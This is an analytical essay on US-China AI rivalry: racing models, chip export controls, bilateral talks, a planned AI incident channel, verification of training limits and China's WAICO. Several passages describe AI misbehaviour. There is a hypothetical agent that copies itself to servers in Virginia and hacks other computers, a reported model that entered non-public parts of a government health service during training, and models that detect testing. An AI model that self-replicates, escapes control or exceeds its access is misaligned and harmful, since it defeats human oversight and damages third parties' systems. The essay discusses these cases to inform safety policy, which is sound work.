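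China's current rules probably do little to change American expectations. Washington can't infer from a rule that makes a chatbot refuse political questions whether a Chinese lab would pause training a dangerous model. DeepSeek's new release policy is more relevant, although it doesn't cover training either. A rule that restricted unreleased models would be much better evidence, if Americans could check whether companies obeyed it.

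### Which game are the two countries playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries. The conclusion depends on assuming that governments care more about falling behind now than about losing control of AI later. Some officials surely do, but they could change their minds.

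Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that racing to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, makes sense only if the AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that a system that powerful would also threaten its owner. The rival might attack the data centres before the system was finished, its makers could lose control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. In their example, each side scores 10 if both are cautious and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 2 and the cautious side scores 0. With these numbers, caution gives a side the higher expected score if the chance that the other side will be cautious is above one in nine.

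That threshold is much lower than two-thirds because Katzke and Futerman chose numbers that make racing look very bad. They also describe a case in which a government would still race. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that both games are possible, along with two others. Its model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. The outcome depends on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be, how much winning is worth, how far apart the countries are, and how certain they are that anyone can build superintelligence.

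| Situation | What the countries do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it trusted the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader fears a catastrophe, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing more than a catastrophe, especially when they are close |

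China is behind the United States, so its caution would matter most in the subversion case, where an American pause would otherwise let China overtake. The gap has narrowed recently, which is a bad sign in this model because close competitors are the most tempted to race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited now but growing as more people worry about losing control of AI.

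A Chinese effort to catch up doesn't prove that China would refuse to slow down later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms. When they cooperate, the follower races while the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits until either that research or the follower catches up. When the danger is moderate, this pattern and an unrestrained race are both stable, so which one occurs depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do.

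The two countries are probably closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma if their leaders believe that a catastrophe is a real possibility. A leader who thinks that superintelligence is controllable and that the first country to build it will dominate the world would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each government's goals therefore matter.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Most evidence suggests that the Chinese government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about building superintelligence first. Its AI+ initiative covers manufacturing, education, health care and scientific research. Speakers at a World Economic Forum panel, described in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy rather than as a race to human-level AI. Chinese participants at Davos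 have an interest in sounding unthreatening, but several foreign observers say much the same. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in Sinica in July that Beijing puts AI's long-term development ahead of a sprint to build the most advanced model. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

Spending seems to support this view. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone. Alibaba's plan, among the most ambitious in China, is worth about $53 billion. But Chinese companies have less money and can't buy the best American chips. They might spend far more if they could, so the gap is weak evidence that they want to spend less.

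China's own chip policy is better evidence, because Beijing chose it. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese regulators limited imports to protect the domestic chip industry. Beijing would probably have taken the chips if it thought the next two years would decide who ruled the world. The decision is therefore evidence against a short-term race but not against long-term ambition, since a government preparing for a contest of ten or twenty years might limit imports too.

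Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than this account of the government suggests. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks about human-level AI as a turning point. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". These statements will alarm people who expect self-improvement to decide the contest, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* concludes that, on current assessments, China is not close to achieving it.

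Chinese and American speakers may also mean different things by "human-level AI". Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, found that Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. An American official who hears a Chinese executive promise human-level AI may imagine a system that can disarm the US military when the executive means one that can run a warehouse.

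Analysts disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) calls the idea of a shared race misleading, because American companies are racing and China is not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is slightly more cautious, saying that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". *China is betting on spreading AI* (Choyleva, 2026) argues that China can pursue frontier AI and widespread adoption at the same time.

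It isn't even clear that China is ahead in adopting AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares surveys that contradict each other. In 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. China's lead is much clearer in factory robots. It had about five times as many as the United States in 2024.

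Choyleva's view fits the evidence best. China's government is not racing to build superintelligence, but it supports companies that want to reach the frontier, and it could change course if self-improving AI seemed likely to decide the rivalry. For now, China can still be cautious, because a government that doesn't expect to win or lose everything in the next two years can accept a delay of several months.

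### How each side uses the other

American opponents of regulation often argue that it would help China. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba's roadmap in warning that a one-sided halt to superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Rendall and colleagues collect similar statements. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme to reach human-level AI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants policies that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. He has a commercial reason to say this, since such policies would leave Meta with fewer rules to follow.

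One reply is that China regulates AI too. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society's account, points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all released after China's rules on generative AI. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation would give China the lead, but it is less convincing to people who oppose limits on training, because China has no such limits. Chinese companies have shown that they can keep up while testing their chatbots' answers and filing paperwork, but not while pausing the development of dangerous models.

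Some Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American caution. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and American politicians argued about it. Chinese experts dismissed both sides as attempts to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and apparently took the story from *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately think. But it shows how easily people can present a safety proposal as a hostile act.

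The distrust is mutual. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China has little willingness to make and keep firm commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. With this much distrust, both sides in the two-player example would put the probability that the other is cautious well below two-thirds, and both would race even if each would have preferred not to.

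Talk of a race can therefore help to cause one. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. Companies can contribute to this without meaning to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind, to the United States rather than only to a private company. They might likewise take an American lab's boast about self-improving AI as a sign of what the US government intends.

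### What the new chip rule does

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to stop Chinese companies from catching up. These companies got around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. According to Graylin, they still do most of their frontier training this way, on chips comparable to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell generation.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals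 about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas American companies build clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The public can comment until 19 January, so some details may change.

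*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (US Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives national security as the reason for the rule and doesn't mention AI safety, so any effect on catastrophic risk would be a side effect.

### Do chip controls buy time for safety?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the main safety argument for keeping the United States ahead of China. He argued that a country can give up part of its lead to make its systems safe only if no rival is close behind. Chip controls could help preserve the American lead.

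There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese companies down. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Huawei's chips. Projections cited in Congress suggest that China won't make a chip as good as the H200 until 2028. If the new rule closes off most foreign data centres before then, it could have a larger effect than earlier controls did.

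Critics point out that the gap shrank while the controls became stricter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says it fell from 12–14 months to roughly two or three, which is at the low end of current estimates. The controls did not stop China from catching up, but the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

It is harder to show that anyone uses the extra time for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some delays this year, but a lead over China doesn't give OpenAI a lead over Google. The controls would do more for safety if American developers also agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

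The controls give Chinese developers little reason to cancel safety tests, although developers complain that the controls make their models less safe by leaving too little computing power for testing. If a lab has 10,000 chips and needs 100 of them for safety tests, losing half its chips would raise the tests' share of its computing power from 1% to 2%. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all took new precautions this year despite the controls.

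A lab that falls behind may also cut corners because it wants to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind were more likely to choose it, and players also reacted to their opponents' earlier choices. A company has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, so it may behave differently from a person in an experiment. Still, the result supports the Chinese developers' conclusion better than their own explanation does. If the pressure to catch up is the problem, more chips would help mainly by closing the gap, which Washington wants to prevent.

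The damage to trust is easier to observe. Export controls and American blacklists have replaced tariffs as the main grievance Graylin heard, and the most common request was to remove companies from those lists. Several people told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power. The claim is self-serving, but Chinese officials who believe it will expect the United States to be less cautious, and so will have less reason to be cautious themselves.

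The United States could test the developers' claim at little risk by licensing a limited amount of computing power for safety tests run by an outside organisation. The companies' training teams would have no access to it. If Chinese labs then submitted more models for testing, a shortage of chips was probably part of the problem. If they didn't, American officials would have a better reason to dismiss the claim.

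## Can talks between China and the United States reduce the risk?

Talks could soon reduce the risk from accidents and criminals, because both countries are exposed to them and can exchange warnings and testing methods without trusting each other much. So far, the two governments have said humans should control nuclear weapons and have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither step limits what a developer may build or release. Such limits would need inspections, which neither government has agreed to.

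### From Geneva to Washington

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Government talks in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Trade talks in the United States | First AI exchange within the trade negotiations |
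| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Plans for an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | By the American account, agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions |

The Geneva talks never had a second round. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they stalled after the second Trump administration took office. The Asia Society blames the choice of negotiators. Most were general diplomats and security staff who knew little about the technical side of frontier models and had no authority over them. That may be part of the reason, but new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects anyway.

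The talks restarted in 2026 with different people in charge. During the Beijing summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry said only that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue. The next exchange took place as part of the trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When a reporter asked the foreign ministry in October when the new dialogue would meet, its spokesperson referred the question to the responsible Chinese authorities, Beijing Daily reported. The foreign ministry, which represented China in Geneva, therefore no longer seems to be in charge of the talks.

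Trade negotiators are closer to both leaders than the Geneva delegations were, which should help them get decisions. But a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI talks too. Washington tried to keep the dispute over chip export controls out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American proposal excluded those controls.

The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government instead published its own summary. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording from Xinhua (2026), *Urgent*.

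| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. This may be only a difference in vocabulary, but it could cause trouble if an official later read "SI" as covering only the most advanced systems. The channel might then not be used for an attack involving a cheap open-weight model.

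The two sides' agendas also differ. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On the 17th, the day before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi met on the 19th. On the 24th, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a session or a joint text by early December. Officials may have met privately or counted the summit as the exchange.

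China and the United States still haven't published the practical details of the incident channel. This is a slightly bad sign, because people close to the Chinese negotiators had told Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, that time was short in September and that the two sides would work on specific issues in November (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Trump and Xi have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

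The Shenzhen summit produced an agreement on military AI, but accounts of its scope differ. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, in which neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Caixin's headline on the meeting said the two countries would ensure that AI always remains under human control, and didn't mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

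The Lima statement, which says that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, is narrower and clearer. Nobody can verify compliance, since an inspector would have to examine the software each country uses to command its nuclear forces. Both governments will probably comply anyway, because no leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so the statement probably changes little. It also doesn't cover a commander who decides to launch because an AI system has mistaken a missile test for an attack.

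### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent at a company in Hangzhou copies itself to rented servers in Virginia and starts breaking into other computers. The company's engineers notice and would have to tell a Chinese official. That official would need to decide that the incident is serious enough to report and have permission to tell the Americans. Someone in Washington would have to be on duty, understand the message and reach the company that owns the servers, which could then shut the agent down.

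Only a few parts of this procedure are public.

| Question | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Agreed in September |
| Who reports? | The government whose country's model is involved, according to Bessent; no office named |
| What triggers a report? | A "serious" incident; no public definition |
| How quickly? | "Swiftly", according to Bessent; no deadline |
| Who answers? | Not public |
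| What must the other side do? | Not public |
| What if a government hides an incident? | No announced consequence |

Yuyuan Tantian raises most of the same questions, including what to do if one side fails to report. It also wants the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. Sing Tao Daily listed runaway agents among the risks the two sides hope to agree on, so the channel should at least cover a case like the one in Virginia.

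Bessent's description leaves out an important case, in which the victim makes the call. If an unknown agent appeared inside a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to ask whether it was American and whether anyone had sent it on purpose. Christopher LaRoche worries that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China might have suspected one if the service had been Chinese.

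A government that had launched a real attack could also call it an accident. To be believed, the American official would have to offer useful information, such as the addresses the agent was using, its instructions and a way to stop it. The two sides would need to decide in advance which of these details to share, because lawyers and intelligence officials would probably object to sharing any of them during an emergency.

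The channel fails if any one step fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company tells its government about 60% of incidents, the government passes on 50% of those warnings, the other side answers 70% of the time, and it then acts quickly enough in half of those cases. Only about 10% of incidents would lead to useful action. If a clear threshold for passing on warnings raised the government's share from 50% to 90%, the total would nearly double, to 19%. Agreeing on a definition of which incidents to report may therefore do more for safety than improving the communications equipment.

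Even a perfect channel between the Chinese and US governments would help only after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, accepts such a channel as a good first step and argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### Would anyone answer?

China and the United States have had political and military hotlines for years, but China has a poor record of answering them in a crisis. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials left calls from the US embassy unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top Asia official, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung unanswered for hours. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks to protest against a visit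 to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. China agreed to restore the cancelled talks only in November 2023.

Some calls between the two militaries have worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. But officials had arranged both calls in advance, and neither followed a clash between the two militaries.

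These cases suggest that China is least likely to answer when it is angry with the United States or when its leaders haven't decided what to say. An AI accident needn't begin with a quarrel. If a Chinese agent escaped by mistake, both governments would want to stop it, and an early call could save Beijing some embarrassment. An American agent inside a Chinese power company would be more like the balloon incident with the roles reversed. The channel will probably work better for obvious accidents than for suspected attacks, although a misunderstanding over a suspected attack could do far more damage.

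The two governments could make it more likely that calls are answered by letting technical staff respond without asking their leaders first. Regular test calls would also show whether anyone was answering. Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, which seems right given the history. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but that China's one-page statement gave few details.

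### Four agreements, from easiest to hardest

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Means of checking | How mature they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Whether the other side hides incidents | Reports from victims and security companies | Fairly good across borders, poor inside a laboratory |
| Common tests | Whether the tested model is the one in use and showed its full abilities | Repeat tests; digital fingerprints of the weights | Usable for identity, weak for hidden abilities |
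| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Whether companies publish dangerous models or let criminals obtain them | Tests of published weights; security audits | Good for publication, weak for theft |
| Limits on development | Whether anyone secretly trains a forbidden system | Chip records, monitoring of data centres, inspections | Good for finding large sites, experimental for what their chips do |

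**Sharing incident reports** is the easiest option because a true warning is useful even from a government that hides other incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommends "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would begin with limited information, some of it already public, and share more over time. This would reveal little at first, but officials would get practice describing incidents in terms the other side understands.

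Common tests are harder to agree on because a good test can reveal how to do something dangerous or what a government knows about hacking. For example, the US executive order of June 2026 creates a classified test to decide which models need special attention. Chinese officials aren't allowed to see its threshold, so they can hardly adopt it.

Chinese and American testers also have unequal access to each other's models. American testers can download and examine Kimi K3, but Chinese testers can't do the same with OpenAI's best models. The Asia Society reports that when Chinese researchers ask for access to the systems they are supposed to evaluate, Washington can easily see the request as an attempt to get American technology.

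The two countries still have plenty to discuss. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to evaluate models that detect they are being tested, and how to build test environments that can contain models. Each country would benefit if the other's laboratories got better at this, even without a promise of restraint. The Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be an easier subject than hacking, because neither country wants third parties to gain such abilities, while accusations of Chinese cyber operations make the United States wary of discussing attack methods.

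**Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups** was Bessent's stated aim in May, and both governments have good reasons to want it. But this would require more of China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Chinese companies might have to stop publishing their best models, while American companies would have to protect their closed models from theft and refuse criminal customers, which they already have commercial reasons to do.

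Publishing a dangerous model in breach of an agreement would be easy to detect, since anyone could download and test it, but by then the weights would be public. The theft of a model might leave no trace outside the company that lost it, and the company might not disclose it. The two governments would also need common tests before they could agree on which models are too dangerous.

**Limits on development** could do most to prevent loss of control, but they would be the hardest to agree on and to verify. Suppose the two countries banned training runs above a certain size. A site with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 needs roughly 150 megawatts of power, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity records can confirm the scale, but neither can show whether the chips are being used for a banned training run or to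 answer customers' questions.

Inspectors could find out more from the chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. A developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the records. They could check a small sample of the chips. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the 10,000 about 95% of the time.

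That calculation holds only if inspectors know where all the chips are. If the 10,000 were in an undeclared building, inspectors could check every declared chip and find none of them. American sales records would help to locate them but would not cover smuggled chips or those Huawei makes in China. Developers will also learn to train the same model with fewer chips, so a secret site could be smaller and harder to find.

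The chips themselves would cause suspicion. Fudan University writes that American rules requiring exported chips to pass through the United States for testing have increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. A monitoring device that Washington approved would presumably cause the same fears, so both sides would have to design or inspect it together. The device would also have to protect trade secrets. No two rival governments are publicly known to have used such a system to check each other's AI training.

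James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, says arms control is not a suitable model for AI at this stage. He thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he prefers to discuss standards and guidelines. China has not offered to accept anything stricter. In December a reporter asked its foreign ministry about a global, verifiable pause in AI development, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said countries should pursue if China took part. According to Yicai, the spokesperson called for better measures against loss of control and for talks at the United Nations, but did not say whether China would support a pause.

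### Can the two governments deliver?

The analyst Chris McGuire doubts that China would keep firm commitments on AI safety. This is a strong argument against a limit on training that nobody can check, because a country that obeyed it alone could fall behind. It is a much weaker argument against exchanging incident reports or testing methods, because the United States would learn something even if China later withdrew.

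American commitments are not very reliable either. The Geneva talks lapsed after the United States changed presidents. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an agreement signed this year would survive the next election.

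Even if both governments sincerely wanted an agreement, they might lack the right people to carry it out. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, cannot order a company to delay releasing a model. In April, its new head lost the job after four days because the White House objected to his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. CAISI's closest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network of institutions that does no testing itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner.

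The Asia Society expects the two countries to spend at least one or two years building several narrow arrangements rather than a single treaty. It also hopes the talks will push China to give a few of CnAISDA's members more authority over testing. That would be useful even if the two governments never signed anything, because those members could examine a dangerous Chinese model and warn the leadership.

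Optimists argue, with good reason, that talks can help because both countries are exposed to misuse of AI. A criminal who attacks hospitals or spreads a pathogen could harm Chinese and American citizens alike, and neither government gains if terrorists get better weapons. This explains why Bessent could propose cooperation against non-state groups while otherwise competing with China. But sharing a danger doesn't settle who should make sacrifices to prevent it. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Chinese officials may conclude from this that Washington wants them to restrict open-weight models mainly to help American companies.

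Experts from the two countries have found it easier to agree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement of "red lines", under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Later that year in Venice, participants called for verification research and international preparations for AI emergencies.

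These statements could help the governments define a serious incident, since they already name several kinds of behaviour that both Chinese and Western experts consider unacceptable. They are weaker evidence of what the governments would accept, because the dialogues attract scientists who already worry about catastrophe and who cannot commit their countries to anything. The Asia Society says American officials have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers. It plans to watch whether Beijing's negotiating team includes Zeng Yi, the researcher who has argued for slowing down.

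## Does China's international rule-making help or hinder?

A deal between China and the United States would leave out about 190 other countries, where criminals can also download open-weight models and an escaped AI agent could find servers to run on. China has spent three years proposing rules and organisations for those countries. Its proposals mention severe risks more often than they used to, but most are about access to AI, and none requires developers to do anything. So far this work has probably done very little to raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe.

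### What China has proposed and signed

In November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Two weeks earlier, Xi Jinping had announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. It is still the basic statement of China's position, and China reproduced it in a 2025 submission to a UN commission. The initiative opens with the risks of AI that are hard to foresee, and calls on governments to give equal weight to development and *anquan*.

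| Text | China's part | What it asks for on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Author | Human control of AI, tests that depend on the level of risk, keeping AI from terrorists and organised criminals |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Signatory | Shared research on the most capable models and policies based on risk |
| UN resolution on capacity building (July 2024) | Main sponsor | Very little; it is about training and access |
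| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Author | Risk testing, sharing of threat information, emergency response |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | Participant | Regular scientific reports and meetings |
| Chair's statement in Shanghai (July 2026) | Chair | Early warning, emergency response and international crisis management |

None of these texts binds companies. The strongest wording in a Chinese text is the call for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms" in the 2026 chair's statement, as reported by the World Internet Conference. But a chair can usually issue such a statement without all participants agreeing to it. In 2024, when China needed the votes of most countries, it wrote a resolution about helping poorer countries catch up in AI.

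The two UN bodies are the most inclusive places to discuss severe risks. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) created a panel of scientists to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva the same month. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or stop an AI model's release, and both exclude military AI.

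At the Geneva meeting, China and the United States argued mainly about growth. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Washington warned against heavy regulation, while Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Neither argument addressed catastrophic risks, and open models are the Chinese export whose misuse is hardest to prevent.

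### What is WAICO for?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's most ambitious proposal, because it creates a permanent body. China suggested it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. Most of the others are Asian, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Eight more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members. Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify the agreement. The foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running.

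China is probably the only WAICO member whose companies build frontier models, so a WAICO rule on frontier development would in practice bind only China, which hosts the organisation.

Safety is a small part of WAICO's aims. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that should guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists three objectives: wider cooperation, more access to AI, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The main functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Those functions do not include testing models for dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents.

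The plans for WAICO's first years have a similar focus. CCTV News reported three areas of work. The priority is training, joint research and technical help for developing countries. WAICO will then match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. The third area is support for the United Nations, including its development goals.

The same report's promise that WAICO will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any member's AI development matters more for catastrophic risk. It will reassure governments that fear foreign control of their AI industries, but a useful safety rule nearly always constrains somebody. If WAICO proposed that members test models for biological weapons knowledge before release, any member could object that the test was unnecessary.

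WAICO's powers are harder to judge. The agreement covers its structure, decision procedure and membership conditions, but the official summaries don't include the voting rules or the budget. Their references to sovereign equality and consultation suggest that members will decide by consensus, though that is a guess. The best-known resource so far is China's offer of 5,000 training places. Using most of them to train officials in AI for farming or tax collection would do nothing to prevent catastrophes, but using a few hundred to teach people to investigate AI-enabled cyberattacks could help quite a lot.

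WAICO could also use its work on standards to improve safety. If its members agreed on a common test of whether an AI agent stays within its permissions, Vietnam or Tanzania could require the test without having to develop it, and a Chinese company that wanted to sell there would have a commercial reason to pass. WAICO's published aims allow this but don't commit it to doing so.

### Who represents Chinese AI safety abroad?

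In late 2023, Britain and the United States created government institutes to test AI, and China had no obvious counterpart to send to their meetings. The government did not choose one of the several Chinese institutions that had some of the expertise. Instead, senior experts joined these institutions into a network called CnAISDA, which they presented in Paris around the time of the AI summit there. The network includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

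CnAISDA's well-connected researchers can attend international meetings, explain Chinese views and bring foreign ideas back to officials. They do not speak for Chinese companies and cannot commit the government to anything.

Because CnAISDA is a network, it would have more difficulty arranging a joint test than a government institute would. UK AISI has its own testers and agreements with developers, so it can examine some models before release and report the results to ministers. CnAISDA would have to ask a member such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory to run the test, and the laboratory would have to persuade a company to provide the model. One advantage of a network is that its members can keep talking to foreigners when relations between governments are bad.

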